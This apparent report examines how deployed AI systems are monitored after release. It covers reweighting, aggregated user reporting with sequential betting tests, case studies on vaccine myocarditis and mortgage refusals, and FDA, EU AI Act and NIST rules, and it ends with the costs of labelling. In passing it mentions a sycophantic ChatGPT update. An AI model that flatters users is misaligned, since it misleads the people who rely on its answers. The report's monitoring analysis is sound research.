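A developer can check whether the users who left already differed at the start from those who stayed. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a 28-day study of an AI tool for changing habits, makes this comparison. But in one part of the study only two people finished and four dropped out, and with so few people, finding no difference is very weak evidence that the two groups were alike.

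Another remedy is to weight results to a fixed reference population. If $s_g^{*}$ is group $g$'s share of that population, the developer reports

$$E^{*}(t)=\sum_g s_g^{*}\,e_g(t).$$

With the launch shares as the reference, the example gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% in every period. But weighting assumes that the members of a group who stay resemble those who left. It fails when half of B has a 10% error rate and the other half has 70%:

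| Long-run measure | All of B has 40% error | Half of B has 10%, half 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Current users | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Current users, weighted to launch shares | 13.0% | 10.8% |
| Newcomers in their first period | 13.0% | 13.0% |

Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few people. If each of B's 25 remaining users supplies one case, the margin of error on B's 40% error rate is about 19 percentage points. Misra and colleagues had a similar problem when they weighted countries to make them comparable, because their comparison group then gave only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries. If a group has disappeared completely, weighting can't be used at all.

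The developer also needs to know who belongs to each group. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), many platforms don't collect data on race or ethnicity, or have it for only a small fraction of users. Choosing a reference population is also difficult. Launch users are a convenient choice, but they may already exclude people the product was never going to serve well. ChatGPT's earliest users, for example, seem to have been mostly men, so weighting to that mix would reproduce an imbalance that has since disappeared.

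Recruiting people from outside the product avoids this dependence on current users. Howard University and Google collected 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states, partly because recordings from voice products contained too little natural speech in the dialect. The researchers held community events and then invited people to contribute recordings over three weeks. People seem willing to help, as 75.5% of respondents in Liang and Wassink's survey said they would provide voice samples, though one insisted on payment. Recruitment takes time, and volunteers may speak more carefully for a study than they would at home. A single round of recordings also can't show what a group will want from the product two years later.

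Asking people why they left can reveal causes that logs can't, such as price, a better rival or embarrassment at having to repeat themselves. But a random sample of leavers would contain few people from a group that has already shrunk. In the example, 100 people eventually leave each period, only 10 of them from B. If one in five answers a survey, the developer hears from about two people in B, who may be unusually angry or patient. The developer should contact more of B's leavers and start early, while there are still many to ask. In the first period, 40 people from B leave, so the same response rate would give eight answers.

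## Finding affected groups from people's own reports

Most of the methods described so far work only if an evaluator already knows which groups to measure. People's own complaints can reveal a group that nobody had thought to check. In 2020 and 2021, the nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that non-English speakers were the worst affected.

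Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue that AI systems should have permanent channels for such reports. A related paper provides a statistical test for finding the affected group. The test can raise an alarm after a few dozen reports, but it depends heavily on who chooses to report.

### How aggregated individual reporting works

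In aggregated individual reporting, people describe bad experiences with one particular AI system. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts if they show a pattern. Dai, Raji and colleagues give four examples, of which only the vaccine system fully exists:

| System | Who reports | What a report contains | What triggers action | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccines | Vaccinated people | Vaccine, side effect, age and sex | A side effect is reported unusually often | Further research, public notice |
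| A bank's loan algorithm | Loan applicants | Personal traits, claim of discrimination | One group suffers more harm than others | Evidence for a lawsuit |
| AI scribe that writes doctors' notes | Healthcare workers | Free text, the note and its edits | A recurring error that matters to patients | Guidance for doctors, feedback to the vendor |
| ChatGPT | Users | Free text and the conversation | Dangerous behaviour on a wide scale | Return to the previous model |

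The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer can fix the model, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it usually knows little about the system beyond what the reports contain.

Many existing channels collect reports but don't combine them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, and the bank must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues report that researchers have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. By contrast, staff at the US vaccine database look for side effects that are unusually common across all reports.

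### Comparing shares of reports and shares of users

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test whether a group files more than its share of reports. Let $s_g$ be the group's share of users and $q_g$ its share of reports. The administrator chooses a factor $\beta$ and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that

$$q_g>\beta s_g.$$

If speakers of one language make up 10% of users but file 30% of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 3. This could mean that the system harms them more often, or that they complain more readily. To separate the two, let $h_g$ be the group's rate of harm and $\rho_g$ its number of reports per harmful event, with $h$ and $\rho$ the same figures for all users. Then

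$$\frac{q_g}{s_g}=\frac{h_g}{h}\times\frac{\rho_g}{\rho}.$$

The administrator can't use reports alone to tell the two factors on the right apart, so they have to assume a limit $b$ on how much more readily any group reports than average. If a group is over-represented by at least $\beta$, its rate of harm is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. With $b=1.5$, the group in the example suffers harm at least twice as often as the average user.

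The test rests on four assumptions:

- The administrator knows each group's share of users.
- Each report records the traits that define the groups.
- Reports arrive independently of one another.
- No group exceeds the assumed limit on reporting.

The second assumption limits which groups the test can find. The test can check every combination of recorded traits, so nobody has to suspect beforehand that young men are affected, but it cannot find a group defined by accent if the form does not ask about accents. Free text can help because a reader or a language model may notice that many complaints mention the same thing.

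The first assumption is a problem for products whose users change. Suppose a group with an average error rate grows from 5% to 25% of use. It will file about 25% of reports, five times its old share, and an administrator who still uses the 5% figure will mistake the group's growth for harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues consider changing shares fairly easy to handle, but the administrator has to be able to track them. OpenAI could track the share of use in each language, but an outside body would have to rely on whatever OpenAI published.

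### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. If a team runs twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%.$$

A team that tests twenty groups every month runs 240 tests a year and should expect about 240 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms.

If the team instead re-tests one growing collection of reports, the results are not independent, because each test reuses most of the earlier data. The chance of a false alarm is roughly 20% after twelve tests and keeps rising, so a team that never stops testing will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong. Dividing the 5% among a fixed number of tests solves the problem for one year, but not for a reporting system with no planned last test.

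Dai, Gradu and colleagues solve this with a sequential test, which remains valid however often the team looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains tests of this kind as bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The team starts with an imaginary \$1 for each group. After each report, it multiplies the group's money by

$$1+\lambda(x_t-\beta s_g),$$

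where $x_t$ is 1 if report $t$ came from the group and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the group's share of reports is no higher than $\beta s_g$, the bet loses money or breaks even on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a bet ever turning \$1 into \$20 is then at most 5%, however long the betting continues. An alarm at \$20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the system.

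For twenty groups, the team raises the limit to \$400 per group. The chance of ever raising a false alarm in any group is then at most 5%, whereas the ordinary tests would produce twelve false alarms a year.

This protection delays real alarms. In the language example, take $\beta=1.5$ and $\lambda=1$. A report from the group multiplies the group's money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group files 15% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the bet breaks even. If the group files 30%, its money typically grows by about 7% per report.

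| Type of test | Reports needed to detect the group |
|---|---|
| One planned test of one group | 22 |
| Valid at every look, 1 group | 42 |
| Valid at every look, 20 groups | 85 |
| Valid at every look, 400 groups | 127 |

With 22 reports, the planned test has an even chance of success; the other figures are approximate averages. Checking the result after every report roughly doubles the number of reports needed, and so does testing 20 groups instead of one. Going from 20 groups to 400 adds only 42 more, because the money grows exponentially with the number of reports. The published test also has to estimate a good value of $\lambda$ from the reports, so it needs slightly more of them.

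A group's size matters much more. If a group makes up 1% of users and files 3% of reports, it is still over-represented by a factor of 3, but testing that group alone takes about 500 reports instead of 42.

### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first applied their method to reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, taking them from the US vaccine database in the order they arrived. They defined 29 groups by sex, age band and combinations of the two, and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from national data. They set $\beta$ to 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm.

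They compared the betting test with two versions of a simpler test, which counts a group's reports and raises an alarm when the count far exceeds the expected number.

| Test | Males aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Counting, exact guarantee | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting, exact guarantee | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

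All three tests identified men aged 18 to 29 first. For that group, the betting test, which has an exact guarantee, required 27 more reports than the test with an approximate guarantee, which delayed the finding by about a month. Vaccination of 12- to 15-year-olds began only in May, which helps explain the later dates in the other column.

The published studies that singled out young men came later, but the test might not have saved all of that time, because the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that doctors' early case reports could have prompted the search. An administrator could also test every side effect from the start. With 1,000 side effects and 29 groups each, the betting test would need only about 2.2 times as many reports per side effect, by the same arithmetic as above. It would be harder to work out which of the resulting alarms reflected real harm.

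A larger or better-targeted trial could in principle have measured this risk before the rollout, but the harm was so rare that the trial would have needed an enormous number of young men.

### Mortgage refusals

The second case study used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in that year's loan approvals among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether complaints could have revealed such disparities. No complaints existed, so they simulated them for about 183,000 applicants. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

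The experiments covered three patterns of reporting, because people who were refused a loan for good reason might also complain. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. "Actual risk" is the first flagged group's true rate of harm relative to the average.

| Who reports most readily | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Actual risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Actual risk |
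|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Under all three patterns, the test found groups that really were worse off, even when most complaints came from people it was not meant to find. But a stricter $\beta$ made it far slower. If 1% of the 183,000 applicants had complained, there would have been 1,830 reports, enough to trigger an alarm at a $\beta$ of 1.2 but not 1.8. The researchers recommend beginning with a low $\beta$ and raising it later, which their method allows without restarting the test.

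The counting test with the approximate guarantee was faster but less reliable. In one setting, with $\beta=1.6$ and most complaints from people with poor finances, it flagged groups whose actual risk averaged only 1.05. The alarm was statistically correct because those groups were over-represented among the reports, but they had suffered barely more harm than anyone else.

An average hid these disparities. The lenders could have calculated refusal rates by group from data they already had, without waiting for complaints. Reports would have mattered most to the applicants, who could not see how the lenders had treated other people.

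Other researchers had already established the harm in both case studies. The studies show that the test can find a known problem quickly, but an administrator would also want to know how often it flags groups that have not been harmed.

### Groups that report less

Suppose a system harms a group twice as often as average, but its members are half as likely to report each harm. The two factors cancel, so the group's share of reports equals its share of users and the test will never flag it. The test allows for over-reporting through the assumed limit $b$, but it does not correct for under-reporting. If the test doesn't flag a group, that is therefore very weak evidence that the group is safe, especially as some of its members may have stopped using the system without complaining.

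Some users report problems far more often than others. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied written feedback on an AI scribe at a large US hospital system. Of 470 doctors, 415 submitted none. The other 55 commented on 467 of 50,123 patient visits, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments. The feedback was useful for finding kinds of error. Of the 390 comments left after the researchers removed those unrelated to safety, 72 concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. But another 67 concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. A test that compared specialties would probably have flagged sleep medicine because of that one doctor. Counting each person once would fix that, but the data would still lack reports from the doctors who submitted no feedback.

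Some people cannot easily report problems themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, and every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit. Feedback forms can also limit what people report. According to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), feedback menus always let users complain about the quality of an answer, but only sometimes about harm or bias.

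Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that reports are one-sided and that participation may be low. They note that administrators can check a sample of reports, and that researchers in other fields have developed ways to estimate how reporting rates differ between groups. They think these problems call for careful design but are no reason to avoid building such systems. That is a fair reply to anyone who would reject reports altogether, but it does not justify replacing direct measurement of known groups with reports, even though reports are cheaper than paying graders for labels.

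### Organised campaigns

A sequential test limits false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by people who coordinate their reports. In the language example with twenty groups, ten reports in a row from one group would turn \$1 into about \$470 and trigger an alarm. Ten people could do this together on the day the system opened. Later, it would usually take more than ten reports, because ordinary reports from other people would have reduced the group's money.

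Dai, Raji and colleagues call this a serious concern and compare it to "review bombing", in which crowds flood a product with bad reviews. They suggest paying only for reports that turn out to describe a real problem, and argue that only experience with a working system can show how people would behave. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, as it does for vaccines. An administrator could also require proof that each reporter has used the product.

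Honest reports can also arrive in waves, for example after a news story. The reports are then no longer independent, so the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested related alarms on real streams of forecasts that violated the alarms' assumptions. The alarms went off in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running any such alarm on data known to be free of problems before trusting it. For a reporting system, that could mean checking how often it would have flagged groups during a period when direct tests found no gap between them.

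### Failures that users don't notice

A patient may never learn that an AI scribe recorded the wrong dose. Unfair treatment is especially hard to notice because people have to compare their own treatment with other people's. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of risks that chatbot users had reported, only 4.52% concerned fairness.

Combining reports solves part of this problem. A refused applicant does not have to prove discrimination, or even be sure of it, because the evidence comes from the pattern across many reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues would also let relatives and friends report. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, used a separate form for second-hand accounts, with fields for the affected person's age and country. But nobody can report for users who get bad advice from a chatbot and have no one close enough to notice.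 Expert reviewers have to read the answers to find failures that neither the user nor anyone nearby would recognise.

### Reporting systems in 2026

In June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that did everything they propose for an AI product, though several projects do part of it.

The method closest to continuous monitoring uses posts that people write anyway. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and they run a public site that adds new posts daily. Their software derives topics from the posts, and a sequential test raises an alert when a chosen topic becomes more common. Run on past posts, the test would have raised an alert on 29 October 2024 about the use of ChatGPT for therapy, more than five months after the release of GPT-4o but about six months before the sycophantic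 update. Testing more topics at once typically delayed alerts by a few weeks.

The date of the alert depends on choices the researchers made in hindsight. They picked therapy as the topic to watch, and the software raised no alert when they used the topics it had derived in March 2023. The alert also concerned a growing use of ChatGPT, not a failure. OpenAI could still have learned from it in 2024 that its tests should cover people who seek emotional support, a year before the company published such tests.

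Forum posts are much less useful for finding affected groups, because writers rarely give their age, sex or first language. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of complaints on the forum involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, although such uses make up only about 2% of messages. The test's formula cannot convert that share of complaints into a rate of harm, because people who have lost a companion are probably much more likely to post than people who find the new model worse at spreadsheets.

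Other collections count incidents but don't record how many people were at risk. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched an OECD database of news reports for US cases that linked chatbots to self-harm. It found 8 in 2024 and 77 in 2025. More people were using chatbots, and journalists and lawyers were paying more attention, so the increase does not show that chatbots became more dangerous.

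Cal OES, California's emergency services office, links from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page to an official portal where developers and the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced AI models. The office's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, so its results are not yet public. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, each incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The required information does not include who was harmed, so the state could not use it to compare a group's share of reports with its share of users.

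## What regulators ask for after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requires American device makers to report injuries and to retest a device when they change its design. The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty to monitor, which begins in December 2027. Neither requires companies to publish a model's error rate for each user group at regular intervals after release.

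### Changes agreed in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA review before changing an authorised AI device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. Repeated reviews would be slow for a model like the veterans' readmission model, which needed six recalibrations in under ten years. The company can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The agency published guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the final version on August 18, 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

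A plan for the readmission model could allow recalibration whenever predicted readmissions exceed actual readmissions by a set margin. It could also require the company to check, separately for men and women, how many readmitted patients the new version misses. This check would have mattered in the veterans' data, where recalibration restored the model's accuracy but made it miss more of the patients who were readmitted.

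*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only about 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) reported such a plan.

A change plan also covers only changes the company makes to the model, not changes in the patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's quality rules require verification after release when the design changes. The frozen surgical models got worse for a decade without any design change, so these rules would never have required a new test.

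*From Bench to Bedside* notes that companies must also report serious injuries and malfunctions. Like California's incident reports, these can't give an error rate on their own, because that also requires the number of patients in the group. They may also miss a risk score that is slightly too low for thousands of women, since people may never recognize it as a malfunction.

### What the FDA has proposed since 2025

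In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It stated that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the draft was not yet for implementation. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

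The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which set no policy, asked how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency acknowledged that many devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which metrics people use, what prompts a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. It named patient demographics as one cause of drift but did not ask about results by group.

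In August 2026, the agency followed with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the discussion paper's ideas for monitoring, which include repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of output. The FDA also asked how a device maker should detect changes to a model that another company supplies. An unannounced update of that kind may have caused the largest jump in the interview agent's scores.

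The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty at launch in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This trade makes sense only for failures that no launch test could have found. Lenz doubts that the FDA will make this trade. Earlier guidance allowed something similar for other devices, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use it.

None of this is binding, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The more than 500 comments submitted gave conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

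The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring infrastructure. In *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) reports a new contract for it and says regulators have had no central way to track the more than 1,600 authorised AI devices in use.

### The 9% figure

A review of the public summaries of 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 found that 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, meaning a study that follows new patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites this review for the broader claim that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools in health care include a plan for surveillance after release.

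The share of companies that monitor their devices could be higher than 9%, because a simpler monitoring plan might not have counted and a public summary need not include everything the company sent to the FDA. It could also be lower, since a company may never carry out a study it has planned. The figure is better evidence of how little the public can see about monitoring.

The same review found that only 25 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people the device was tested on or intended for. For the other 667 devices, even if the company later published results by race, readers could not use the summary to compare them with results at launch. Reporting has since improved, but in 2024 only 15.5% of summaries included race or ethnicity.

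### Monitoring as a series of statistical tests

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. Their proposal covers models that predict or diagnose, not chatbots. The hospital first tests whether its patients, or the relationship between patients' data and outcomes, have changed since launch. If so, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen more than is acceptable. It then looks for the affected group, collects labels for that group and recalibrates the model.

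The performance test compares two hypotheses:

$$H_0:\ M_0-M_1\le\tau\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ M_0-M_1>\tau,$$

where $M_0$ is performance at launch, $M_1$ is performance now and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable fall. Suppose $M$ is overall accuracy and $\tau$ is 3 percentage points. A group with 5% of patients could then lose up to 60 points before the overall figure fell by 3. Collecting more cases would not help, because the test is correct to find that the average is still acceptable.

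Dolin and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a second test, which looks for any change in the combined pattern of patients' traits and the model's right and wrong answers. It can detect a decline in accuracy for one group even when the average stays the same. But it can also raise an alarm when only the mix of patients has changed, so a hospital would still have to check whether the model had become worse for anyone.

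Regulators leave open how to search for affected groups. This is hard because a search through many groups will almost always find one where the model seems to have declined. Suppose a hospital checks 100 separate groups, with 100 cases from each at launch and 100 now, and the model is right 90% of the time in every group throughout. By chance alone, accuracy in the worst-looking group would typically appear to have fallen by about 10 percentage points.

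The paper also argues against three rival methods. Updating the model continuously requires frequent labels and leaves regulators without a fixed version to check. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened but not which patients it affected. Conformal methods, which track how unusual new cases are, assume cases arrive in no meaningful order, which Dolin and colleagues consider unrealistic in hospitals. The same objection applies to their own proposal, because the tests they recommend assume cases are independent and come from a stable population within each period.

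*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* already criticised reliance on statistical tests in 2024 because they leave out the people around the model. It cites a study in Thai clinics of how an AI system for detecting eye disease affected patients and nurses' decisions. The sepsis alerts support this objection, since Michigan's nurses were overwhelmed before anyone had measured accuracy. Hospitals need both kinds of evidence, because staff can notice when there are too many alerts but are unlikely to notice that a model misses slightly more women than men.

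### Article 72 of the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. A provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the system must monitor it too and pass relevant information to the provider.

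Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. An interview agent that evaluated applicants in the EU would normally count as high-risk. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because some people confide in it, so Article 72 would not have required OpenAI to monitor how ChatGPT answers people with delusions. The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

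The duty was to begin on August 2, 2026, but changes agreed that year postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty covers systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. A company could therefore keep selling an old model without monitoring it while its users changed, which is the same gap as in the American rules.

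Article 72 sets no interval between checks and does not mention results by group. Other parts of the Act require providers to document a system's accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used. A regulator could reasonably argue that monitoring must keep those figures up to date, but a company could read Article 72 as allowing it to track only an overall average.

### What NIST found

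There is little agreement on how a regulator should fill in these details. Rao and colleagues described this problem in NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report on monitoring. Participants in their three workshops, which had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, reported a lack of trusted standards and of reference data with reliable labels. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

Participants wanted to know more about who uses a system, but worried about invading users' privacy to find out. One asked how to keep certain groups from suffering a disproportionate share of harmful events, but the report offers no method. One participant also asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report leaves open how often to monitor and who should do it.

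The report surveys problems and contains no requirements. The table compares it with the other instruments as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Results by group | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | In force, optional | Only if the plan includes them | At each planned change | Mainly the company; the FDA approves the plan |
| FDA injury and malfunction reports | Mandatory | No | After each event | The FDA and the public |
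| FDA draft lifecycle guidance | Not in force | Not required | Not fixed | Not settled |
| FDA request (2025) and discussion paper (2026) | Questions only | Not required | Periodic tests suggested | Not settled |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Begins 2027–2028 | Not mentioned | Not fixed | The company; authorities can ask |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Research report | Not required | Open question | Not applicable |

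### Should monitoring be mandatory?

The best argument for a legal duty is that companies have little reason to monitor voluntarily. Participants in NIST's workshops said that customers may not pay for monitoring, that competition rewards speed and that companies lack incentives to report incidents. A company that publishes a high error rate for one group also risks criticism that a more secretive rival avoids. Requiring every company to publish the same figures would reduce that disadvantage.

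The American Hospital Association also wants models measured after release. It told the FDA that bias, invented output and drift make this necessary, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The association asked for monitoring in proportion to risk, and for incident reports that capture differences between a model's training data and its real patients.

Industry groups worry about rules that are too broad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework miscalibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. The letter therefore argues more for careful rules than for none. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that two associations of device makers, AdvaMed and MDMA, objected that the FDA's 2025 draft was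 written for complex AI and did not address simpler systems.

Regulators can reasonably ask less of simple devices in some respects, but even a simple model can perform worse when its patients change, as happened with the frozen surgical models.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reports of harmful events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. Opponents of monitoring could also cite this fairly good record, but it is weak evidence that monitoring is unnecessary, because a higher error rate for one group can go unreported.

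A more serious objection is that a detailed rule could require statistics based on too few cases to be informative. Even the veterans' health system had too few Native American patients for a quarterly check of its mortality model, and most companies have far less data. A rule would need to set a minimum number of cases and let companies pool results over time or across hospitals. The need for pooling is a good reason for a regulator to build shared infrastructure. A single evaluation interval for all products would also be hard to justify, because the interview study produced only a very rough estimate for one product and the right interval depends on what each round costs.

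These objections apply much less to a rule that companies repeat the launch test after every update, including a supplier's updates, and break down the results by group. The company already has the test cases and their labels. This rule would still miss drift in a model that nobody changes, so regulators would also need to require some checks on recent cases, at an interval each company has to justify.

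## What a year of repeated evaluation costs

A hypothetical chatbot handles a million conversations a month. Its users belong to eight language groups, the smallest with 2% of use, and at launch it fails in 10% of each group's conversations. Every quarter, the company checks whether any group's error rate has risen to 15%. At \$5 per conversation, human grading costs about \$109,000 a year. The same arithmetic works for any system whose answers a grader can pass or fail.

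### How many cases each group needs

The company first decides how often it can accept a wrong result. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the rise it cares about. The second figure is the test's power. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for comparing two groups that also works for comparing one group in two periods:

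$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled cases in each period, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two error rates. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. For a rise from 10% to 15%,

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.09+0.1275)}{0.05^2}\approx 680.$$

Checking eight groups four times a year therefore takes 8 × 4 × 680 = 21,760 labels, which cost \$108,800. The company also needs 680 cases per group from launch as a baseline. If its launch test had fewer, completing the baseline costs up to \$27,200 more.

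These figures assume that the company samples each group separately. A simple random sample would need about 34,000 conversations to include 680 from the smallest group, and labelling that many every quarter would cost about \$680,000 a year.

Smaller changes are much more expensive to detect:

| Change to detect | Labels per group per quarter | Labels per year | Cost at \$5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
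| 10% to 20% | 200 | 6,400 | \$32,000 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 21,800 | \$109,000 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,840 | 122,900 | \$614,000 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,750 | 472,000 | \$2.4 million |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 117,700 | 3.8 million | \$18.8 million |

The last row is based on the rate of disallowed mental health replies that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, human graders would spend almost all their time reading acceptable answers, so a developer has to look for risky conversations first.

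Making many comparisons also raises the cost. With 32 comparisons a year at the 5% level, the company should expect 1.6 false results, half of them apparent improvements. Dividing the 5% equally among the 32 comparisons solves this, but it raises the number of labels needed to about 1,400 per group and the annual cost to about \$223,000.

Fairness drift, a change in the gap between two groups' error rates, is harder to detect than a change in one group's error rate because it depends on four estimated rates instead of two. If one group's error rate stays at 10% while the other's rises to 15%, the company needs about 1,250 labels per group in each period to detect the wider gap.

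### What people charge for labels

Prolific, a company that recruits online workers, recommends paying them at least \$12 an hour and usually charges corporate customers a 42.8% fee on top, according to its page *Get expert human feedback, fast*. At that minimum, an hour of work costs about \$17, so \$5 buys about 17 minutes, enough for one person to read a fairly long conversation or for two people to read a shorter one.

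Simple labels can be much cheaper. In a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels cost 8.3 cents each. By contrast, *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an expert oncologist at up to \$500 an hour. The table applies published prices to the 21,760 labels in the example.

| Kind of label | Price per label | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Online worker, short comment | \$0.083 | \$1,800 |
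| Online worker, meaning of "they", usable answers only | \$0.93 | \$20,300 |
| Writing expert, score for one text | \$1.11 | \$24,200 |
| Price assumed in the example | \$5 | \$108,800 |
| Oncologist, ten minutes | \$83 | \$1.8 million |

The second price comes from *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which nominally paid 41 cents per example but had to pay all the workers and used answers from only some of them. Carefully recruited local students cost 69 cents per example, but less than those workers per usable answer. The writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) earned \$10 for scoring nine texts. Two experts scored each text, so a company that wanted the same check on their judgement would pay twice the price in the table.

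### Using a model for most of the grading

Automatic grading can cost far less than human grading, but its errors can bias the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to use many automatic grades while correcting them with a small number of human labels. For an error rate, the estimate is

$$\hat e=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j}_{\text{failure rate by automatic grades}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction from human labels}}.$$

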